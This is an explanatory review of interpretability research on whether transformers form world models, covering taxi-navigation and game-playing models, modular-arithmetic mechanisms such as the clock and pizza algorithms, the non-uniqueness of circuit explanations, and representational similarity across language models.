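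The researchers made three versions of the data. The first has 2.9 million shortest routes, and the second has 31 million routes that would be shortest in simulated traffic. The third has 91 million random walks through the streets, generated without the taxi records. They trained one transformer on each version to predict the next direction, using the same design as GPT-2, an early language model.

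All three models produced valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of new pairs of origins and destinations, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. The models also passed two standard checks for a world model. Their top predicted turn was legal almost 100 per cent of the time, and linear probes on the last layer identified the taxi's current intersection with 91 to 99 per cent accuracy.

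### Why legal moves are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has captured all the rules of such a system if it always permits exactly the legal next moves. But a model that is nearly always right may have captured almost none of the rules. Their example is cumulative Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into a seven-column grid until it is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes an illegal move only if that column is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, the program's move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

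The earlier lift example shows the same weakness. "Up" and "down" are both possible on floors 1 to 4, so a network that did not distinguish those four floors could still give perfect answers about the next move. To check whether it distinguishes floor 3 from floor 4, a tester needs a longer sequence such as "up, up", which is possible from floor 3 but not from floor 4, because the building ends at floor 5.

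The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, generalises this to systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Once duplicate states have been merged, any two that remain can be told apart by at least one sequence of moves that is possible from one but not the other. The shortest such sequence can be long, in which case a test of single moves will miss the difference.

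### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues based two tests on this theorem. Let W(q) be the set of sequences possible from the true state q, and M(s) the set that the model accepts after history s. The model accepts a sequence if it gives every move a probability above a threshold ε, normally 0.01.

The *boundary* between two states is the set of shortest sequences that separate them. These are possible from q₁ but not from q₂, although everything before their last move is possible from both. B_W(q₁, q₂) is the true boundary. B_M(s₁, s₂) is the boundary according to the model's outputs, after a history s₁ that leads to q₁ and a history s₂ that leads to q₂. Two scores compare them:

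precision = |B_M(s₁, s₂) ∩ (W(q₁) \ W(q₂))| / |B_M(s₁, s₂)|

recall = |B_W(q₁, q₂) ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B_W(q₁, q₂)|

|A| is the number of sequences in A, and A \ B is the set of sequences in A but not in B. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

The *distinction* test applies both scores to pairs of different states. The *compression* test uses pairs of histories that reach the same state. The model scores 1 for a pair if it makes no distinction between the two histories and 0 if it makes any.

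A taxi's state consists of its current intersection and its destination. The researchers take two routes that lead to the same state, sample 30 continuations of one, and check whether the model also accepts them after the other. The test is strict because a single rejected move means the model fails on that pair, and if each continuation is 70 moves long, there are 2,100 moves to check.

| Model | Next turn legal | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
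|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths in traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model's outputs distinguish different states almost perfectly, but in half the cases they also distinguish two routes to the same state. This fault appears only in longer continuations. When Vafa and colleagues limited continuations to one move, the model's compression score was 100 per cent. This score also depends on the threshold, ε. With ε at one in a million, compression rises to 99 per cent but distinction recall falls to 11 per cent. No threshold they tried gave the model high scores on all three measures.

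### Impossible streets and detours

Vafa and colleagues illustrated the fault by drawing the map that the models' routes imply. Their algorithm starts with the true intersections and follows each route along real streets for as long as it can. When a route makes a turn that does not exist, the algorithm adds the false street that lets the rest of the route continue furthest. The map built from 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes had streets whose directions did not match their labels and others that would need flyovers.

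Scattered mistakes might also have produced a map this tangled, so the researchers randomly corrupted true routes at the model's error rate. The map built from those routes was much cleaner, which rules out isolated mistakes as the explanation. However, the model could still have the right map but lose track of the taxi's position. Its errors would then cluster, and after a wrong turn it might give directions that make sense from a different location.

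The detour test measures whether the fault matters in practice. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. When they replaced 1 per cent of turns, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent, and when they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 6 per cent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 93 per cent of the time when they replaced half the turns, and 51 per cent when they replaced three-quarters.

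Two Othello networks showed a similar contrast. Li and colleagues had trained one on championship games and the other on random legal games, and the two performed about equally on the standard checks. On the compression test, the championship network scored 0.00 and the random-game network 0.98. When random legal moves were substituted 10 per cent of the time, 5 per cent of the championship network's games remained valid, compared with 97 per cent for the other. Champions play only a narrow range of positions, so training on their games may do little to teach a network the general rules.

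Vafa and colleagues also tested chatbots from 2024 and earlier on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. In the compression test, the researchers gave each model two lists of clues that allowed the same seatings and checked whether it accepted the same further clues after both. GPT-4 scored 0.21, and Qwen 1.5 110B scored highest, at 0.53.

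Vafa and colleagues concluded that the taxi models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), a news item, described a model that gave near-perfect directions without having formed an accurate internal map. However, all of the evidence came from outputs, except for the location probe, which the models passed.

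### The map inside the random-walk model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal states of the random-walk model, which has 48 layers with 1,600 dimensions each. For every intersection, they averaged the activations over training rides that passed through it. They then assigned each state in a new ride to the intersection with the nearest average. At layer 18, this method was correct at least nine times out of ten for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

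The researchers also edited the model's encoded position. They chose two intersections, X and T, each one move from the same destination but in a different compass direction. With the taxi at X, they subtracted the activation direction for X from layer 11 and added the one for T. If the model uses the encoded position, it should then make the turn that leads from T to the destination. In 200 cases, it did so 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when the edit used random intersections and 0 per cent without an edit.

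A map also needs streets connecting its intersections. Each intersection's average activation encodes which turns are legal there, and passing it through the model's own output layer gave exactly the right set of turns for 99.4 per cent of intersections. To test whether the model also encodes where those turns lead, Beckmann and colleagues added an intersection's direction to the activations, fed in a turn, and measured which other intersection's signal grew most. It was the correct neighbour for 76.6 per cent of streets. In a separate test, probes not trained on the starting intersection identified the correct neighbour 89.2 per cent of the time. The evidence for streets is strong, but weaker than the evidence for intersections.

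The model keeps track of its position using positions it encoded at earlier steps. Erasing those earlier positions from rides of 27 to 34 moves reduced accuracy in decoding the current intersection from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Erasing the same number of random directions in the model's activations made no difference.

The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, a plane in the activations where the angle gives the direction of the destination. When they set this angle themselves at each step, the taxi travelled in the chosen direction with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, over 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent. Making legal moves and finding a destination therefore depend on different parts of the model.

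### Losing the place

If the map is good, the impossible turns need another explanation, and Beckmann and colleagues trace them to superposition. The model stores 4,516 intersection directions in a small part of its activation space (244 dimensions hold 90 per cent of their variance), so a signal for one intersection also partly activates others. The true intersection's signal is usually by far the strongest. When it weakens and the noise grows, a wrong intersection's signal can become stronger, and the model then favours turns that are legal at that intersection.

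Many of these mix-ups are harmless. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one. The model can then recover its position from earlier steps.

The test routes used to draw the tangled map made serious mistakes more likely. Their origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training, so some rides were still at least 20 moves from the destination after 60 moves. Such states make up 0.1 per cent of states in ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent in the test, but they account for 57 per cent of the test's impossible turns. Even so, only 8.5 per cent of the test rides included an impossible turn, and the current intersection could be decoded 99 per cent of the time.

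Interventions support this account. Just before the model made an impossible turn, the researchers removed the noise from the position code and left the true signal in place. This cut the probability that the model gave to illegal turns by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure.

Only about 49 per cent of impossible turns directly fit the explanation that intersections overlap. In another 29 per cent, the strongest wrong intersection had almost no overlap with the true one, which Beckmann and colleagues describe as outside the superposition regime. That type made up 49 per cent of failures in the detour test. A corrupted position signal explains more of the failures than interference between overlapping directions does.

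The compression test challenges their account most directly, because it seems to show the model treating one place as two. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, both routes decoded to the same, correct intersection.

Two internal states can decode to the same intersection and still differ in ways that affect later moves. To find the cause of the failures, the researchers fixed 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when destinations were 1 to 4 moves away, but fell to 0.167 when they were at least 61 moves away, and illegal moves became about 150 times more frequent. If the two routes in a pair had left the model representing different locations, the score should have been low for nearby destinations too. The failures seem to arise during the long continuation, when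 the model loses track of its location.

As a final check, Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's direction after every move. The compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691, and success in the detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. More than a quarter of detour rides still failed, even though the model was receiving its true position. The added signal doesn't remove the noise, which may explain some of these failures.

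### The models trained on shortest paths

This defence covers only the random-walk model. Beckmann and colleagues took the same measurements on the other two taxi models, and on two narrower random-walk models from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). In the table below, an intersection counts as decoded if the method identifies it at least 90 per cent of the time. The position edit counts as working at an intersection if it succeeds in more than half of attempts there. The detour test replaces three-quarters of the turns.

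| Model | Intersections decoded | Position edit works | Streets decoded | Compass error | Detour success | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0.0% | 0.101 |
| Shortest paths in traffic | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% | 0.054 |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% | 0.524 |
| Random walks, narrower | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 77.5% | 0.523 |
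| Random walks, narrower, with NextLat | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 78.5% | 0.556 |

The shortest-path models track direction, but there is little sign that they have a usable map. A better decoder might still find one. In a separate experiment, a trained linear probe read the taxi's position from the shortest-path model's activations with 92.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.9 per cent for the averaging method. But edits along the probe's directions moved the taxi only 20.5 per cent of the time, compared with 35.5 per cent for edits along the averages. The activations contain the position, but nobody has shown that the model relies on it as the random-walk model does.

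*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* supports this division. In it, a model trained on exploratory routes builds a coordinate system and, by its middle layers, no longer depends on the list of past directions. Models trained on goal-directed routes depend on those directions in every layer. A model trained only on efficient routes can predict them without learning how the rest of the city connects.

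### What survives of the original finding

Vafa and colleagues define recovery of a world model by the sequences a model accepts, and by that definition none of the taxi models recovered a world model of Manhattan. Later work doesn't change this result. The random-walk model accepts different continuations after equivalent routes, and it breaks down under heavy detours. The behavioural tests also ranked the training methods correctly, since the random-walk models did much better than the shortest-path models on detours, compression and the internal measures.

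It was a mistake to infer a bad map from the model's impossible turns. A good map with unreliable positioning can produce the same turns, and the reconstruction algorithm converts them into false streets in either case. The remedy depends on which fault the model has. A model with a bad map needs to learn the streets, whereas Beckmann and colleagues suggest training the random-walk model on more rides that are long and still far from their destination, though they have not tested this.

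Their defence also has limits, because a world model in the strong sense must generalise to new situations, and the random-walk model's positioning generalises only partly. Beckmann and colleagues prefer to ask which abilities a model has, such as representing streets, tracking position and choosing a direction, rather than whether it has a world model.

A high compression score can mislead as well. Beckmann and colleagues trained another narrow model and tested it as it learned. After 200 of its 300,000 training steps, it scored 0.404 on compression, although only 1.8 per cent of its rides stayed on real streets. A model can produce the same wrong continuations after two different histories, so the score means little unless the model can navigate.

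NextLat, a training method from Teoh and colleagues, adds a small network that learns to predict the main network's next internal state from its current state and the next move. They prove that if both this prediction and the ordinary prediction of the next move are perfect, the internal state contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. Ordinary training does not require this, because a transformer can look back at every earlier move. In the table, NextLat improves the decoding of streets considerably, but detour success and compression only slightly. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several moves ahead raises compression on the taxi data, and that adding an objective for its internal states improves performance on detours.

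### Testing what a model learns next

Another behavioural approach looks at how a model learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call their version an *inductive bias probe* in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, although it does not read activations. In the lift example, a researcher would randomly assign each floor a label of 0 or 1, train the network further on a few labelled lists of moves, and see how it labelled the rest. A network that keeps track of the floor should give the same label to "up, up" and "up, up, up, down", because both end on the same floor. The researcher would then repeat this with many random labellings.

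Let φ(x) be the true state after input x, and m_D(x) the model's answer after further training on a small dataset D. The two basic measures are:

R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

The first score rises when the model gives the same answers for identical states, and the second rises when it gives different answers for different states. Reported scores range from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

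One task was almost identical to the lift, with five positions in a line. On this task, a transformer whose preferred next move was always legal scored 0.483 and 0.677. On Othello, a trained transformer scored 0.703 and 0.624, while one that started from random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843. Training the transformer to predict Othello moves had not made it more likely to generalise by board position.

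In the best-known example, a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass.

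These results show that a model does not readily apply the right structure to a new task, but they are weaker evidence that the structure is absent. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on Othello and on variants with different rules. As with the original Othello network, probes could read the board from the model's internal representations, and editing those representations changed the predicted moves. In models trained on two games, directions found for one game worked nearly as well for editing the other's board. A network can therefore use an internal board to predict moves and may still learn an easier pattern when trained further on a few examples.

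Vafa and colleagues found that their models tended to group positions that have the same legal next moves, even when the boards differ. The random-walk taxi model does something similar with intersections, yet it also has an accurate map, and the grouping makes its errors less harmful. So evidence that a model groups states this way does not show that it cannot tell them apart.

### An opponent that looks for mistakes

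Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, use a test that needs no probability threshold. They trained 24 transformers on chess games and tested whether each was *sound*, meaning that it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. One illegal move is enough to show that a model is unsound, so a program searches for one by playing White against the model. At each turn, the program picks the legal move that makes an illegal reply most likely.

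None of the models was sound. Those with the most training data made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary tests. Yet the program forced an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against a model trained to predict the next move in 10 million random games. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time, but this rose to 86 per cent when each game began with 60 random moves. Detours of the kind used on the taxi models were about as effective as random play at forcing illegal moves, so a model that survives them may still have serious faults.

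Balogh and Jelasity also compared the models' moves with the board that a probe read from their activations. They used an opponent that tries to make the probe misread the board. For models with large training sets, at most 19 per cent of the illegal moves it provoked would have been legal on the decoded board, and the rest were illegal on both boards. They conclude that the decoded board has little causal role in most of their models. But their probes read only the last layer, where little computation remains. In the taxi model, edits to position worked best at layer 11 of 48, so a board that influences the moves might be easier to find earlier in the network.

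### Mistaken maps in a language-model agent

The taxi and chess models are small and can do only one task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar explanation of errors in GPT-OSS-20B, a general language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a complete text picture of a grid with walls, and it had to reach a goal square one move at a time. They compared its moves with the best possible ones on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15.

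The agent's accuracy fell on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not change accuracy significantly, so the agent passed that test of consistency. However, irrelevant objects affected the agent. When the grid contained a key but no door, the agent picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves went towards the key.

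Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. It classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and usually placed the agent and the goal in roughly the right area. Of the agent's moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58 per cent were optimal on the reconstructed one. The researchers infer that many apparent failures to pursue the goal come from inaccurate beliefs about where things are.

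This is the same kind of diagnosis as in the taxi case, but the evidence is weaker. Beckmann and colleagues changed the encoded position and saw the route change, whereas the grid study's results are largely correlational. The probe also marked the agent and the goal on too many squares, and a grid with several possible goals makes more moves look sensible. Some of the apparent mistaken beliefs may therefore be probe errors. The reconstruction was also 75 per cent accurate before the model reasoned about its move but 60 per cent afterwards, so the timing of the reading matters. A more direct test would be to edit the encoded goal and check whether the agent heads for the new square.

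## Small networks that do modular arithmetic: competing accounts of one mechanism

Inspecting the taxi model's internals overturned a conclusion that researchers had drawn from its outputs. Inspection can serve as a general remedy only if different researchers who examine the same network reach the same account of it. Addition modulo a prime number is a good test of this because the task is simple, the networks are tiny and several groups have analysed them, but those groups still disagree about what the networks do.

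### Adding on a circle

Adding modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. A clock face works modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. A network for this task receives two numbers, a and b, and gives a score to every possible answer c from 0 to p − 1. Its answer is the c with the highest score.

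Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The network showed grokking, a delay between fitting the training data and generalising to new sums. Regular activations shortened this delay for modular division. The researchers worked out from the weights and activations that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles.

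The number x sits at the angle wx, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the circle's frequency, which sets how many places apart consecutive numbers are. With p = 7 and k = 1, w is about 51.4 degrees, and 3 + 5 goes as follows:

1. The network turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees, or (−0.90, 0.43), and 5 is at 257.1 degrees, or (−0.22, −0.97).
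2. It combines them using two trigonometric identities:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
   This gives (0.62, 0.78), the point at 51.4 degrees, where 1 sits.
3. It gives each answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1.00 for c = 1, 0.62 for 0 and 2, and negative for the rest.

With a modulus of 113, neighbouring answers on a single circle would have almost equal scores. The network therefore uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. For example, with a modulus of 7, adding the scores from circles with frequencies 1, 2 and 3 gives 3 for the right answer and −0.5 for every other answer.

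A weighted sum of these cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the real network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the clock and asked whether every network learns it. The identities in step 2 multiply a value from one number by a value from the other. A standard transformer can do this with attention, because its attention weights depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version with constant attention, which can only add the two numbers' values before the next layer. Both networks reached perfect accuracy on arithmetic modulo 59.

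The network with constant attention uses a procedure called the pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, which for 3 and 5 is (−0.56, −0.27). Every pair that adds up to 1 modulo 7 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The network therefore has to determine which line is nearest to the midpoint, which amounts to determining which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in.

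It does this by doubling the midpoint's angle, from 205.7 to 411.4 degrees, which is the same direction as 51.4 degrees. Doubling an angle exactly would take multiplication too, but |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values. In a simple version, the network turns the midpoint (x, y) into |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. For 3 + 5, these are 0.29 and 0.38, which give a direction of about 53 degrees, and the nearest number is 1. The trained networks use a more complicated approximation.

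Midpoints lie at different distances from the centre, and this affects the scores:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock's score for the right answer is 1 for every pair, while the pizza's is 1.00 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6. The score for 2 + 6 is low because the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre. Using several circles compensates for this, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

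Zhong and colleagues derived two measures from these differences. *Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of the two input numbers (the lists of activations that represent them as they enter the network). The responses are the same if the network adds the embeddings, but generally differ if it multiplies them. The measure was 99 per cent for the constant-attention network and 33 per cent for the standard one. *Distance irrelevance* is the variation in correct-answer scores among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the variation among all pairs. It is low if the difference largely determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.

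An intervention that reduced the embeddings to a single circle supported the same division. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. After this reduction, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

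An evaluator who sees only the answers can't distinguish these two networks, but one who also sees the scores can, by computing distance irrelevance. A developer could publish the scores without releasing the weights. How much a behavioural test can find therefore depends partly on how much of the output the tester receives. But nobody would have known what the pattern in the scores meant without first studying the networks' internals.

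When the researchers mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions, most networks used either the pizza or the clock procedure, with a sharp change from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Some networks seemed to use both, on different circles. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the procedures those networks use for later study.

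According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Zhong and colleagues' account of the pizza algorithm did not explain how a layer doubles the angle. They went through all the layer's inputs and outputs to establish that it does, so one step of their internal explanation rested on a behavioural test of a component.

### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one procedure. It models this procedure on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number is below 91. If it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists.

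A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, so McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks instead use *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that are close together on one of the circles. If the modulus is 7 and the answer is 1, the circle with frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2. The circle with frequency 2 arranges the numbers in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so it gives positive scores to 4, 1 and 5. The circle with frequency 3 gives positive scores to 3, 1 and 6, so 1 is the only number with a positive score from all three circles.

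The theory predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers' results for clocks, pizzas and simpler networks matched this. They also found that replacing neurons with fitted sine waves didn't reduce accuracy in networks trained under many different settings. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently.

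The sum 3 + 5 modulo 7 shows how the verdict changes with the level of description.

| What one compares | Clock | Pizza | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | 1 | Same |
| One circle's score for the right answer, for 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.62 and 1.00 | Different |
| Operation that combines the numbers | Multiplication | Addition, then absolute values | Different |
| Answers favoured by the three circles | {0, 1, 2}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 3, 6} | {0, 1, 2}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 3, 6} | Same |

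Neither verdict is wrong, but they are useful for different purposes. The abstract description explains why networks of several designs all use a few circles. It doesn't predict which sums a network will get wrong when a researcher removes all but one circle, because it leaves out the factor that separates the two formulas. Predicting those failures requires the more detailed account.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, likewise define sameness relative to a chosen level of abstraction and measure it by degrees. They make variants of each model by changing parts that do not affect the task, then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If they do not, the two models probably share a procedure. One task had six known solutions, of which four sorted a list and two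 counted its entries. The average agreement was 0.43 among the sorting solutions but 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions.

McCracken's group later made the stronger claim that the two kinds of network are nearly the same even at the finer level. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock. The combined values before its first hidden layer fill a disc, as midpoints do. They should lie on a circle if the network adds angles before that layer. In a survey of 703 trained networks, those with standard and constant attention had very similar distributions of neuron settings, and Zhong's two measures did not completely separate the two kinds. The paper concludes that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

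That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The paper's theorem assumes that each neuron receives a wave that depends on a plus a wave that depends on b, which rules out the clock. The case therefore depends on how well real neurons fit this assumption, and an appendix reports that some neurons in the standard-attention networks also have a term that depends on the sum, as the clock would predict. The paper's table also lists the difference in gradient symmetricity between the two attention designs as "very strong". The published clock network works more like the pizza than Zhong and colleagues thought, but the two designs still differ.

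### How many explanations fit one network?

These disputes are about which of two or three accounts is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many of all possible accounts would pass the field's tests. They borrowed the term *identifiable* from statistics to mean that exactly one explanation meets the criteria. Testing every account is feasible only for very small networks, so they trained networks on logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

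A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to compute "x or y" and "x and y", then output 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another is to compute "x but not y" and "y but not x", then output 1 if either is true. A full explanation has to include which method the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

Researchers can start from the network or from a candidate algorithm. Those who start from the network look for a *circuit*, a subset of the neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour, and then interpret its parts. Méloux and colleagues required the circuit to give every answer correctly when it ran alone. They also required the interpretation to be consistent, meaning that reading logical values from some neurons and applying the algorithm to them gives the same result as running the network further and reading the values there. Researchers who start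 from an algorithm look for neurons that match its steps. To measure *interchange intervention accuracy*, they replace an intermediate value with the one from a different input, in both the algorithm and the network, and count how often the outputs still agree.

One XOR network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each. A search that started from two algorithms found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

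The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, and no network had only one interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, though the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

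The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra neuron. The full network also may not rely on a circuit that works alone. But the perfect matches for both XOR recipes are harder to dismiss, because the recipes have different intermediate steps and the test involved interventions.

### Whether several explanations are a problem

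Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. By the same reasoning, it is harmless to have two accounts of a network if they predict the same result for every intervention that anyone cares about.

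The best support for this comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers automatically searched five language models for the circuit that copies a word from earlier in a text, using either common or rare words. The 75 resulting circuits differed in structure, and those for rare words were larger, but three results suggest that the models used the same mechanism for both. Connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99 per cent of their performance. Swapping internal states between common and rare words also worked. As a check, the researchers trained small networks that used two mechanisms, and the same tests detected them.

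Not every set of alternatives is so harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its own alternative circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for different circuits that perform the same task in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave the drink to", where the answer is Mary. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each was perfectly accurate with all other connections switched off. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid realisations of a task rather than the only mechanism for it.

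Their results also show why a circuit's success in isolation is a weak criterion. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, although 1,193 of the second circuit's connections were still in place. The second circuit can do the task alone, but it doesn't compensate for the loss of the first in the full model.

The type of intervention also matters. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, which suggests that they store relevant facts. But replacing their activations with those from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Two accounts of these neurons could agree about the effect of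 setting them to zero but disagree about the effect of replacing their activations.

Yavuz also tested questions that need two facts, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question of which country the tower is in could change a model's answer from Paris to France. In 17 of the 28 cases where copying all 12 caused such a shift, two subsets with no neurons in common each appeared sufficient. This was more common when the model only slightly preferred its original answer. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. A researcher who stopped at the first successful subset could have mistaken it for the only one.

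### Similar representations in 16 language models

Exhaustive searches of this kind are impossible in large models, so researchers usually compare those models by measuring how similar their activations are. Many such studies find that different models' activations become more similar as the models get larger. The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* explains this by proposing that the models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether models with similar representations also reason similarly. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

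Their main measure is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). For one layer in each of two models, it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X has a row for each problem and a column for each unit of the first model's layer, and Y is the corresponding matrix for the second model. The researchers first subtract each column's mean, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much problems that produce similar activations in one model also produce similar activations in the other.

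CKA is unaffected by rotations of the axes and changes of overall scale, which is sensible because the order of a model's units is arbitrary. But it also doesn't measure how later layers use the activations. Two lift networks with identical middle-layer activations would have a CKA of 1 there even if one found the floor from the first coordinate and the other from only the second. CKA also depends mostly on high-variance directions, so a small difference that determines the answer may barely change the score.

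Usama and Chang split each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Across 91 pairs of models, average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Usama and Chang infer that the models encode questions in similar ways but reason about them differently.

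The first half of that conclusion needs a baseline, because the shared transformer design alone can produce high similarity. Untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models.

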